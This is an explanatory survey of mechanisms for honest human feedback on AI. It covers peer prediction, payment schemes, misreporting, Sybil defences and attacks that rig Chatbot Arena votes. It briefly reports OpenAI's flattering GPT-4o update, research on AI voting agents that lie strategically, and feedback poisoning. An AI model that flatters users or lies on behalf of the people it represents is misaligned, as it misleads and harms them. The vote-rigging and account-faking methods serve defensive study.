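A charge deters principals from lying because they care which model they get. Hired labelers may not care, and they are tempted to click quickly and collect their pay. A developer can catch careless work on factual questions by mixing in some with known answers, but questions of taste, such as which of two jokes is funnier, have no known answers.

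In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) treat effort and honesty as separate choices that a labeler makes. They define three properties that a payment scheme should have, concerning uninformed answers, honest reporting and effort. They also propose a scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, but had not yet proved that it has these properties.

Most such schemes are forms of peer prediction, which pays labelers according to how their labels relate to other people's. Paying only for agreement doesn't work. Suppose labelers judge whether an AI's answers are rude, and two honest labelers both choose "rude" for 15% of answers, both choose "fine" for 75%, and disagree on 10%. They match 90% of the time, but two labelers who always click "fine" match every time without reading anything.

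A common remedy is to subtract the rate at which the two labelers match on different answers, where any agreement is a coincidence.

| Two labelers' behaviour | Match on the same answer | Match on different answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 90% | 68% | 22 points |
| Both always click "fine" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One honest, one always clicks "fine" | 80% | 80% | 0 |

If the developer pays for the difference, labelers earn a bonus only if they read the answers.

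This can fail badly on matters of taste. Suppose a labeler's sense of humour is the opposite of most people's. Their labels match a random colleague's on 30% of jokes, compared with 50% when the two labels are for unrelated jokes. Honest labels then earn them −20 points, while reversing every label earns +20. The scheme would pay them to hide the minority view that the developer may have hired them to provide.

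The standard proofs avoid such cases by assuming that everyone starts from the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to score language models, calls this assumption unrealistic and proves that it isn't needed when the pool of participants is large and diverse. The labeler with the unusual sense of humour would still mostly be compared with colleagues who disagree, so diversity alone would not help.

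Whether labelers are honest can also depend on how the platform turns scores into bonuses. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that older schemes guarantee only that honest labeling earns the highest average score. If a platform rewards only scores above a threshold, a labeler may prefer a riskier strategy with a lower average. The paper proposes a scheme for questions with two possible answers in which honest labeling has at least as good a chance as any other strategy of passing any threshold.

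*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for rankings by paying a labeler for every pair of options that they and one random colleague put in the same order. For example, someone who ranks A, B, C earns two of three possible points against a colleague who ranks A, C, B. The guarantee covers models such as Mallows's, which treats everyone's ranking as a noisy copy of one shared ranking, so the method too is unsuitable where labelers have opposed tastes.

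### Labelers who copy an AI assistant

Many labelers now correct suggestions from an AI model, which makes laziness harder to detect. Suppose carefully checking a suggestion takes a labeler 10 cents' worth of effort and catches every mistake. If one suggestion in ten is wrong, the labeler has to earn at least $1 per correct label for checking to be worthwhile. If one in 1,000 is wrong, that rises to $100.

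Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if payment is based only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. This includes payment for agreement with other labelers.

One proposed way to keep labelers checking an AI's suggestions is to plant wrong ones in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus to labelers who correct them. If 5% of tasks contain a planted mistake, a $2 bonus makes checking worth an average of 10 cents per task, however good the AI is. The developer must know the right answers to the planted tasks, and labelers must not be able to recognise them. The bonus encourages labelers to pay attention, but someone who catches every planted mistake can still lie about which style they prefer.

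### Weighting labelers by their record

A developer can also reward accurate labelers with influence when the truth emerges later, as with the traffic reports mentioned earlier. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* shows how a plausible formula can encourage lying. Suppose a platform gives a reporter a weight of 1 if their stated probability is within 0.2 of the truth (1 for congestion, 0 for none), 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A driver who thinks congestion is 60% likely has an expected weight of 0.3 if they report 60% and 0.6 if they report 80%.

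The proposed formula is

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where α sets how quickly the weights adjust. With a belief of 60%, the expected squared error is 0.24 for an honest report, 0.28 for a report of 80% and 0.40 for one of 100%, so honesty keeps the most weight.

Some existing systems estimate the truth from the reports themselves and give more weight to people whose reports are close to that estimate. Reporters can exploit this by siding with the majority. In a simulation of the new formula with five reporters, the most accurate one ended up with over 90% of the total weight. That is desirable for traffic, but giving one person so much weight would defeat the purpose of asking many people about values.

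### Objections to charging

How much people will pay depends on what they can afford as well as how much they care. Suppose 60 well-off students would each pay $5 for the admissions chatbot to leave out the Pell Grant, and 40 poorer students can afford only $2 each to have it included. VCG leaves the grant out because the bids are $300 to $80, although the poorer students may lose thousands in aid. The result also affects people who don't bid. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction in which advertisers' bids set their weight over each word a model writes, and notes that a comparable method without money gives everyone equal weight.

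Charging in voting credits, with the same number for everyone, lets people spend more on the questions they care about most without giving the rich an advantage. But the VCG proof assumes that whatever people pay with is valuable to them, and credits are worthless after the last question. If the three groups in the opening example each had 10 credits and only that one question, all three would report 10. Y would win by 20 to 10, and the result would reflect only the number of groups on each side. Credits therefore work better over many questions, with no fixed last one.

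Quadratic voting charges n² credits for n votes on a question, so people get fewer votes in total if they spend all their credits on one question. A person with 100 credits can buy 10 votes on one question or 5 votes on each of four. However, it rewards fake accounts, because four accounts with 25 credits each can buy 20 votes on a single question.

A practical objection is that users won't enter card details to press thumbs down. VCG charges only people whose reports change the result. With a million users, that would be almost nobody, but the provider would still need a way to charge everyone. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* makes a similar point about paying mobile users for each query.

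Sharing the charges among the other participants brings back a reason to lie, though it seems fair. If group 1's payment of 5 went to groups 2 and 3, group 2 could raise that payment to 5.9 by claiming that Y was worth 4.9, and X would still win. Charging is more realistic for companies or departments that share a model under contract, because they are few, identifiable and used to paying for services.

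Bidders may not be able to say what each possible answer is worth to them. Dütting and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ask them to, and their auction needs only one bid from each bidder and access to its language model. Soumalias and colleagues reply that a bidder could then submit a false model.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates values from comparisons, as RLHF does, and calculates VCG payments from the estimates. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The method assumes that the designer knows how consistent each person's choices are. Otherwise, very consistent answers look like strong preferences.

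The deepest objection is that some things should not have a price. Someone who thinks an assistant must never help a stalker does not think $50 would make it acceptable, yet a large enough bid from people who want the help would win. The best reply is to settle such limits by other means and let people bid only on what remains. Sun and colleagues assume that groups share core values and differ slightly in their priorities, and MOSAIC lets the platform rule out replies before anyone bids. This keeps rights out of the auction, but people will disagree about where the limits lie, and letting them bid on that question would put a price on the limits again.

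## Getting truthful reports from people who misunderstand or distrust the rule

Medians, lotteries among labelers and VCG payments can make honesty each person's best choice, but many people don't notice this or don't believe it. The clearest evidence comes from clearinghouses that assign students to places by a procedure called deferred acceptance. Applicants and programmes rank each other. Each applicant goes first to their top choice, which provisionally keeps the candidates it likes best and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants move on to their next choice, which can drop someone it has kept if it prefers a newcomer. Ranking honestly is best because no place is final until the end, so trying a long shot first doesn't hurt an applicant's chances at their second choice.

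### Misreports that could not help

In Israel's clearinghouse for graduate psychology programmes, applicants can rank some programmes twice, once with a scholarship and once without. The scholarships are prestigious and come with no conditions, so hardly anyone should prefer the unfunded place. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place in one of these programmes. On 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out.

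Every email from the system had advised applicants to rank honestly, and the organisers had promised to keep the lists secret. A pop-up alert warned anyone who ranked only one version of a programme, but 68 lists still lacked the funded place. The true rate of misreporting is probably higher, because nobody can tell from a list whether an applicant put the wrong programme first. A later phone survey also missed many cases, as only 29 of the 53 respondents who had made the scholarship mistake admitted it.

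Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed US medical students in 2012, just after they had ranked hospitals for their training. About 17% said their list did not match their true preferences, including 5% who said they had done this for strategic reasons. Simulations of earlier years suggest that at most nine of more than 20,000 applicants a year could have gained by misreporting. Another 11% gave other reasons, often family or location. Many of these students may have ranked hospitals honestly, because they seem to have thought that "preferences" meant only professional ones.

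### When explaining the incentives makes reports worse

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) gave students an easier task. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and participants knew the chance that it was red, such as 80%, and only had to report it. Their chance of winning $8 was one minus the squared error of their report, the same penalty as in the weights for traffic reporters described earlier. All participants read that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning.

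| What else participants saw | False reports |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the size of the incentives | 21.7% |
| The exact chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5% |
| The exact chances and a calculator that combined them | 32.5% |

The exact chances make a small lie look attractive. When the true chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% instead wins 91% of the time if the urn is red and 51% if it is blue, or 83% overall. The lie lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point but protects much better against a blue urn. Another group learned the chances only from feedback after each round, and its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

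Danz and colleagues also had people choose directly among the pairs of chances, without asking them to report a belief. Most did not choose the pair that an honest report would have given them. A developer can run the same test before paying labelers by formula. If people turn down the payoff for an honest report even when they choose among the payoffs directly, a clearer explanation won't help, and the payments need to change.

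### Five explanations and how to test them

| Explanation | What should reduce misreporting if it is right |
|---|---|
| People don't see why honesty is best | A version of the rule with simpler logic |
| They distrust the operator | A rule they can check for themselves, or a check by outsiders |
| They fear disappointment | Not telling them whether their first choice lost |
| They bring habits from other systems | Practice rounds that show what a lie would have achieved |
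| They want to look good | Anonymous reports |

There is good evidence that some people misreport because they misunderstand the rule. In a survey after the 2014 Israeli match, 18% of respondents said it helped to rank a programme higher if they had a better chance of getting in, although the organisers had told them it didn't. Another 21% gave the right answer but couldn't explain it. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues, 2017) reviewed several countries' clearinghouses and found that misreporting is more common among people with lower cognitive ability and those who expect stronger competition.

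Users can be right to distrust a claim that honesty is in their interest. According to Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, the US medical clearinghouse once told students this when its algorithm did not guarantee it, and Google made a similar false claim about its early advertising auctions. Li believes both were honest mistakes.

Fear of disappointment would explain why the weakest applicants misreport most. Israeli applicants whom no programme would accept were twice as likely to make the scholarship mistake. In a laboratory experiment, people who expected to choose last were about three times as likely to misreport as those who expected to choose first. The economist Meisner explains some misreporting by "self-regarding preferences", such as not wanting a favourite to reject you. But weak applicants also lose less from a mistake, so they may take less care.

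Habit may have mattered in Israel, where applicants had good reason to be tactical until the new system began in 2014. Habit explains less about the American students, whose clearinghouse had used its current algorithm since 1998. The wish to look good explains little in Israel, because the lists were secret and a scholarship is an honour. It could matter more for labelers who know that an employer reads their answers.

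### Obviously strategyproof rules

Some strategyproof rules are much easier to understand than others. Suppose a bidder values an item at $40 in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

| Highest rival bid | Result of bidding $40 | Result of bidding $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | Wins and gains $10 | Wins and gains $10 |
| $45 | Gains nothing | Wins and loses $5 |
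| $60 | Gains nothing | Gains nothing |

The higher bid does no better than the honest one in any row, so bidding honestly is best. A bidder who doesn't compare the bids row by row notices only that an honest bid may gain nothing and a higher bid may gain $10.

In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. Suppose the item is worth $40 to a bidder. At $30, the bidder can leave with nothing or stay, planning to leave at $40. Staying can't lose money, so it is at least as good as leaving, whatever the rivals do. Above $40, winning would mean a loss. A second-price sealed-bid auction has the same best strategy and, if everyone follows it, the same result. But in an experiment that Li describes, the price matched the theory in 76% of clock auctions and at most 20% of sealed ones, even though each person played 30 rounds. Zhu and colleagues found a similar difference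 when language models did the bidding.

In 2017 Li turned this into a definition. A rule is obviously strategyproof if the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good as the best possible result of any lie, judged from the first moment when the two call for different actions.

The definition also helps with distrust, because people can check whether a rule meets it without knowing how the rest of the system works. When the US government bought back broadcasting rights from television stations, it made each station an offer and kept lowering it. Most stations could not have checked the algorithms that set the offers. They only needed to see that they should stay in while the offer exceeded what their rights were worth to them and leave once it didn't.

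Under an obviously strategyproof rule, no group can lie together in a way that makes every member better off, either. By definition, the best result the first member to lie could get is no better than the worst result that member could get by being honest. Members could still pay each other to lie.

Sealed majority votes and medians fail the test because an honest report can lead to the outcome a person likes least, while a false one can lead to their favourite. A lottery in which all labelers report before the draw fails for the same reason. The developer can fix the lottery by drawing a labeler first and asking only that person, who then gets what they want by answering honestly and can't do better by lying. Li reports a similar change in experiments where four people divided four goods. When they submitted rankings in advance, 64% of games ended as honest play would predict, compared with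 93% when they chose in turn. The drawback is that a developer who asks only one labeler per question learns nothing about how the others are split.

### Descriptions that show why honesty is best

A designer who can't change the rule can still explain it differently. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) uses the menus described earlier to explain a rule in two steps. Participants first read how other people's reports determine their menu, and then that their own report only picks from it, which makes it clear that lying can't help. The paper gives such descriptions for deferred acceptance and another matching procedure.

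The developer can describe the median from the earlier bluntness example in the same way. The person whose ideal was 8 would read: "The other four reports leave the levels from 4 to 5 open. You will get the level in that range closest to the one you report." The usual description, "we use the middle report", leaves people to work this out. The developer can describe the two steps without the numbers to avoid revealing other people's reports.

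### Labels without a preference behind them

All of this assumes that people have a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that labelers often don't. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, a labeler scored two differently worded requests for the same way of sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0 for harm.

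In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 of these the person had no real opinion, for example about a greeting. In 14 the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot, such as whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. In four the person seemed to have misread the task, and in one the person seemed to have a real but unsettled opinion. The sample is small and the sorting is a matter of judgment, but these cases show why a strategyproof rule isn't enough, because people with no reason to lie may still have no opinion to report.

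### Separating error from strategy

An auditor who finds odd labels can use three checks, each of which has a weakness.

Repeating questions catches careless answers and missing opinions, since someone who is misreporting strategically should give roughly the same answer twice. Of 22 medical students who told Rees-Jones that their list was not truthful and answered again a week or two later, 20 said the same. But someone who misunderstands a question can also answer consistently, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "comforting" every time, so the auditor has to ask labelers what they think the word means.

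The direction of false reports can help an auditor tell strategic lies from mistakes, if the auditor works out in advance which lies the rule would reward. When Danz and colleagues showed people their exact chances of winning, false reports between the true figure and 50% rose from 5.8% to 28.3% of reports on figures other than 50%. False reports towards the nearest extreme rose only from 10.8% to 17.2%. Most of the extra false reports were therefore towards 50%, where the payments offered protection against bad luck. But mistakes can also lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of labelers rated prompts 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half.

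The strongest check for strategic exaggeration is to tell randomly chosen groups different rules. Suppose the developer tells 500 labelers in a pilot that it will average their ratings, and tells another 500 that it will use the median. If 30% of ratings in the first group are 0 or 10, compared with 12% in the second, the 18-point difference is exaggeration in response to the rule. The remaining 12% includes slips, sincere strong views and habitual exaggeration. Repeating questions can identify the slips. The developer should use the rules it announces, since people who catch it lying will have reason to distrust its next announcement.

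### AI agents that vote for people

People may soon leave their reports to AI agents, which could find profitable lies more easily than people can. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 600 small elections under five voting rules. Each election has five voters and three to five options, and in half of the elections the model can gain by voting falsely. The model sees its assigned preferences and everyone else's ballots. Different versions of the prompt ask for a sincere vote, ask for the best result, stress honesty, or cast the model as a voting expert. A program finds the model's best ballot by trying every possible one.

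The paper gives baselines but no results for language models. When a profitable lie exists, a random valid ballot is one 22% of the time, with rates from 13% under Borda to 30% under instant runoff. The test also counts lies told when no lie can help, which matters because an agent that lies under a strategyproof rule can only harm the person it represents.

An agent that can run code needs little skill at voting to find a profitable lie. With five options there are only 120 rankings, so if the agent knows the other ballots, a short program can test every ranking. If it doesn't, it can test each ranking against many guesses about the other ballots. A rule that relies on profitable lies being hard to find will therefore protect a developer less as more people use agents. Strategyproof rules may work better with agents than with people, because an agent can check the proof that honesty is best.

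### Wording and interface

Developers should tell people that honesty serves them best only if the rule makes that true. If a developer gives this advice while averaging ratings, people who follow it lose influence to people who exaggerate.

Where honest reporting is in people's interest, the advice to report honestly should be short. Rees-Jones cites an experiment in which plain advice made people much more honest than a detailed explanation of the procedure did. The full rule can go behind a link for anyone who wants to check it. When Danz and colleagues offered the details on request, one participant in 60 asked for them.

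The question should make clear what counts as a preference. Asking "Taking everything into account, which answer would you want the assistant to give?" avoids the confusion of the medical students who left their families out of their preferences. A "no preference" button lets people without an opinion answer truthfully, though labelers paid per item may overuse it to save effort.

*Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which people reported more truthfully when misreporting required an explicit lie. Submitting a false report with a button that reads "This is the answer I prefer" is an explicit lie, while submitting it with one that reads "Submit" isn't.

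## Keeping one person from reporting as many

The guarantees behind caps, medians, lotteries and payments assume that each account belongs to a different person. In a Sybil attack, one person breaks that assumption by using many accounts.

Suppose 41 people report how blunt an assistant should be, and their ideal levels run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. The person who wants 10 opens nine more accounts, which makes 50 accounts in all. Everyone else has one account and reports honestly.

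| Rule | With one account | With ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of five ratings per account | 5 of 205 ratings (2.4%) | 50 of 250 ratings (20%) |
| Median, using the lower of two middle reports | Bluntness of 5 | Bluntness of 6 |
| Lottery among accounts | 2.4% chance of deciding | 20% chance of deciding |
| Majority vote in which this person's side trails 17 to 24 | Loses | Wins 26 to 24 |
| Differential privacy with ε = 0.01 per account | Can gain at most 1% | Can gain at most 11% |

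Extra accounts give a person no advantage under the earlier rule, which keeps a default unless everyone wants to move it the same way. One person can already block a change, and no number of accounts can force one. But under that rule the default would almost never change.

### Douceur's result

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied networks of computers that know each other only through messages. Without a trusted authority to vouch for them, two identities can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proves four limits on such tests:

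- A participant with ten times the resources of the weakest honest one can pass as ten.
- If the system tests identities at different times, one participant can pass, free up the resources and pass again, without limit.
- If the system accepts anyone whom five members vouch for, five dishonest members can admit any number of fakes.
- If members test newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of five members. With 100 honest members, that makes 20 identities.

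Preventing fakes without an authority would therefore require that participants have nearly equal resources, that everyone be tested at the same time, and that more participants vouch for each newcomer than there are attackers. Douceur considers this unrealistic in a large system. An authority is necessary but not sufficient, because it still has to make sure that nobody gets two identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for doing so.

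### A registry where accounts cost almost nothing

ERC-8004, a standard launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, lets people list AI agents in a public registry and lets anyone rate them. Owners can't rate their own agents, but they can get around this by opening a new wallet (a blockchain account). In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined about 155,000 ratings on three blockchains.

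A new wallet needs money for fees, so researchers traced who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. If several reviewers' wallets led back to the same first funder, directly or through other wallets, they flagged the whole group.

| Blockchain | Ratings | Share from flagged reviewers | Rated agents with no other ratings | Median fee per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 41.4% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
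| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 96.3% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 122,798 | 92.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Wallets with the same funder don't necessarily have the same owner. A cryptocurrency exchange sends first payments to many unrelated customers, and Xiong and colleagues don't mention excluding exchanges, so the rates may be too high. But some of the groups don't look like ordinary customers. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings, nearly three quarters of the total, and 73% of those ratings were a score of 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then went inactive.

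Reviewers can attach a proof that they paid for the agent's service. On Base, 770 ratings had one attached, and 713 of these (92.6%) came from flagged reviewers, the same rate as for ratings with no evidence. The registry doesn't check the proofs, so anyone can make one up. Checking them would make attacking a rival more expensive, because the attacker would have to pay the rival. It would do less to stop owners from praising their own agents, because the payment would come back to them.

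This registry doesn't check identities, so its rates show what can happen when accounts are almost free, but they aren't estimates for services that check who signs up.

### Charging for each account

The simplest defence is to make every account cost something, for example by requiring a phone number. The designer can then compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker would gain. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) show in *Identity Amortization* that this comparison can go wrong because an attacker can use one resource for many identities.

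They illustrate this with older published prices for Google accounts. A verification code for one account cost 14 cents. A SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents and could verify at least five accounts. Each account also needed an email address and a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots), which together cost about 0.6 cents.

| How the attacker verifies 1,000 accounts | Total cost |
|---|---|
| One code per account | $145.70 |
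| 200 SIM cards at 42 cents | $89.70 |
| 200 SIM cards at 14 cents | $33.70 |

An estimate based on one code per account therefore overstates the cost by 1.6 to 4.3 times. Verified accounts sold for as little as $85 per thousand, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. At that price, less than $100 would buy 1,000 accounts, enough to make one answer the likely winner in the earlier coin-toss vote among a million people.

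Raising the price of codes can make honest users pay more without raising costs for attackers who use SIM cards. Limiting the number of accounts per phone number works better. If SIM cards cost 42 cents, a limit of three accounts removes the advantage of using them, because each account then costs 14 cents, the same as a code. If cards cost 14 cents, the limit has to be one, which is a problem for families who share a phone.

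Real attacks may be cheaper still, because the model leaves out attackers who use a number, release it and use it again later.

### Tests that only people can pass

CAPTCHAs no longer reliably separate people from programs. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that solves every challenge in reCAPTCHAv2, a common image test, in no more attempts than a person needs. A comparison of seven solving services and six AI agents found puzzle-based defences broadly ineffective. Agents still fail tests that require a realistic series of actions on a page, but adaptive solvers catch up with each new defence within months.

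Conversation doesn't reliably tell people from programs either. In a Turing test where judges compared a person with a program, they picked a model with a humanlike persona as the human 73% of the time. Attackers could beat tests meant to tell people from programs even without AI. By 2010, they could hire people to solve CAPTCHAs for as little as a dollar per thousand.

In *Human Challenge Oracle*, Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026) propose testing accounts repeatedly instead of once at sign-up. In every period, each account gets a new task that must be solved within seconds, and the answer is valid only for that account. If software cannot solve the tasks and one person can solve at most τ per period, then m people can keep at most m × τ accounts active. An attacker therefore has to pay for human work in every period, in proportion to the number of accounts.

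How much this helps depends on τ, the time allowed for a response. If a task takes ten seconds and can be done at any time of day, one worker can keep 2,880 accounts active in an eight-hour shift. At $10 an hour, this costs under 3 cents per account per day. If everyone has to respond in the same minute, the worker can manage only six accounts, but honest users must stop what they are doing at that minute. The design also assumes that developers can keep finding tasks that AI fails, which looks doubtful if AI solvers catch up within months.

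### Proving that each account is a different person

EU member states have to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. It holds an official record that exists only once per person in each country. Porcelli describes how websites could rely on it without learning who their visitors are:

1. The wallet shows the record to one approved issuer.
2. The person's browser creates random numbers and disguises them. The issuer signs a fixed quantity of them, k, without seeing them. This is called a blind signature.
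3. The browser removes the disguise and gives one signed number, or token, to each site. The site can check the signature, but even together the site and the issuer can't trace the token to the person.

Limiting each person to k tokens isn't yet strict enough for voting. A person can use them to appear k times on the same site, and current wallets let people delete the pseudonym the issuer knows them by and collect k more. One vote per person would need a wallet that always shows a site the same pseudonym for the same person. Porcelli finds proposed designs for such a wallet, but no released wallet that uses them.

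World, a private project, scans people's irises and says it has verified about 18 million people. Another approach is to hold meetings in many places at the same time and give each attendee one anonymous token. Nobody can attend two meetings at once, so this meets Douceur's requirement that tests be simultaneous.

None of these checks shows who decides what an account reports. Idena, a blockchain project, had its users pass tests online at the same time. Organisers then paid participants for access to their accounts, and by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts. A verified person can also hand their account to an AI agent.

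### Vouching and random invitation

In a network of trust, users vouch for each other. An attacker can link fake accounts to one another without limit, but a link to a real person needs that person's agreement. Systems such as SybilGuard therefore treat a large cluster of accounts with few links to everyone else as suspect. This approach relies on real people rarely vouching for strangers.

A developer can also close sign-up and invite people at random from a list, though the protection depends on how accurate the list is. If 10% of the accounts on a customer list are fake, about 100 of 1,000 invitations will go to fakes. A population register with one entry per person avoids this, but it makes whoever keeps the register the central authority. Even with an imperfect list, random invitation makes thorough checks affordable. A $5 identity check costs $5,000 for 1,000 invited people, compared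 with $50 million for ten million users.

| Defence | Privacy | Who is left out | Money and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government identity | The issuer, and possibly the state, can learn who obtains tokens | People without the document or a suitable device | Free to EU users, but someone has to run the issuer |
| Iris scan | One operator collects data from people's bodies | People far from a scanner or unwilling to use it | Special devices and staff |
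| Meeting in person | Others see who attends | People who cannot travel or get time off | Venues and travel |
| Cost per account | A phone number can identify its owner | People who share a phone or cannot pay | Cents per account |
| Links of trust | The system learns who knows whom | Newcomers without contacts | Little |
| Repeated challenges | No name needed | People with some disabilities, or who cannot respond in time | Everyone's time, again and again |
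| Random invitation | The developer knows whom it invited | Anyone not on the list or not drawn | Recruitment and checks |

### Giving near-identical reports no extra weight

A developer that can't check identities can look for repetition in the reports themselves. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, propose weights that limit what an attacker gains from near-copies, however many there are. The designer chooses a way to measure the distance between two reports, and a distance α beyond which reports count as unrelated. The simplest version of the method then works as follows:

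1. Pick a threshold between 0 and α, and link any two reports that are no further apart than the threshold.
2. Group linked reports that have exactly the same links to all the others.
3. Give every group the same weight and divide it equally among the group's members.
4. Repeat this for all thresholds and average the results.

Suppose a consultation receives three unrelated comments, A, B and C, so each has a third of the weight. An attacker then adds nine rewordings of C, and any two versions of C are 0.1α apart. If every comment counted equally, C would get 10/12 of the weight, or 83%. With the new weights, the ten versions count as one group at 90% of the thresholds and together get a third of the weight. At the other 10%, they count separately and get 83%. C's average share is therefore 38%. With a thousand versions, it would be just under 40%.

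An attacker can gain a larger share by making the versions less alike, and language models make that easy. If the thousand versions were 0.5α apart, their share would rise to 67%.

The bigger problem is that the weights would be the same if ten different people had each honestly written one of the ten versions of C. In a toy experiment by Berriaud and colleagues, the method sharply reduced the influence of 20 planted posts but also discounted six similar posts by independent users. They conclude that if the distance measure doesn't distinguish a campaign from real agreement, any protection against repetition will affect both.

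The method would be unsuitable for a vote, because if 90 people submit one answer and 10 submit another, unrelated one, each answer gets half the weight. It is more useful for deciding which comments a reviewer should read, where the aim is to see every distinct argument.

Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no method that uses only the reports can always distinguish copying from independent support, because both can produce identical reports. A better distance measure would therefore not solve the problem. Bara also had a language model write reports from a known number of sources and tested a method that estimates that number by grouping similar reports. Changing how the reports presented the same evidence shifted the estimate by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the real number of sources shifted it by 0.04.

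Bara deals with evidence about facts, where ten people repeating one news article add no evidence beyond the article itself. But when ten people form their preferences from the same article, the AI should still count all ten, because it is meant to serve all of them. The developer therefore needs to know how many people are reporting, and can't tell that from the wording of the reports.

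## Detecting coordinated campaigns in ratings and votes

Ratings can steer a deployed assistant badly even when nobody is cheating, as they did in the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI, whose service had 500 million weekly users, first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account also lists changes to memory and the use of newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, and OpenAI does not estimate how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

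OpenAI's standard tests didn't catch the flattery in an update to its model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and relied on good results from a small user trial. If a coordinated campaign had pushed the model the same way, the result would have looked like a popular update. OpenAI now promises to let testers' judgment block a release even when the ratings are good.

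No public report seems to document a coordinated campaign to manipulate a deployed assistant's in-app ratings. The evidence that such a campaign could work comes from experiments, such as the one in *LLM Hypnosis*, where a single simulated user planted false claims. Researchers know more about attacks on public leaderboards because they can test them offline on large published sets of real votes.

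### Moving a model up a leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It ranks models by their Bradley–Terry scores, one per model, which it fits to all the votes much as developers fit a reward model to labels.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used about 100,000 of the site's votes on 55 models to simulate several ways to promote one of them. They added at most 10,000 votes or ten copies of a model.

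| Strategy | What the manipulator does | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Votes falsely, even on unrelated models | 20 places |
| Prompting | Votes honestly, but asks only about things the favoured model does well | 15 places |
| Nomination | Enters copies of a model that the favoured one beats more easily than its rivals do | 15 places |
| Prompting and nomination | Combines the two | 45 places |

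Smaller rises take far fewer votes. Many models rose two or three places with fewer than 2,000 added votes, or 2% of the total. The 45-place rise is extreme, since only nine models rose more than ten places under the combined strategy, compared with 23 under false voting alone. The easiest models to promote were those just below a cluster of rivals with slightly higher scores.

Searching for dishonest votes won't detect manipulation through the choice of prompts, because it involves none. In a simulation, one small Llama model rose from 38th place to 23rd after battles were added in Croatian, a language in which it did well against the other models.

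### Why votes on unrelated models matter

Suppose model A has won 60 of its 100 battles against model C, B has won 62 of its 100 against C, and A and B have never met. B ranks first. Four people who want A on top then vote for C over B. B's record drops to 62 wins in 104 battles, or 59.6%, and A takes first place although none of the four votes involved A. This tactic, called burying a rival, works here because Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda count.

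Rigging every battle also saves the manipulator from waiting for the favoured model to appear. The site has over 190 models, so a given one appears in only about 1% of battles. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated 20,000 rigged votes on top of about 1.7 million real ones. Rigging only the favoured model's battles raised it by about four places on average, and rigging every battle raised it by about ten. In a further test, the favoured model rose five or six places even though the site never showed it.

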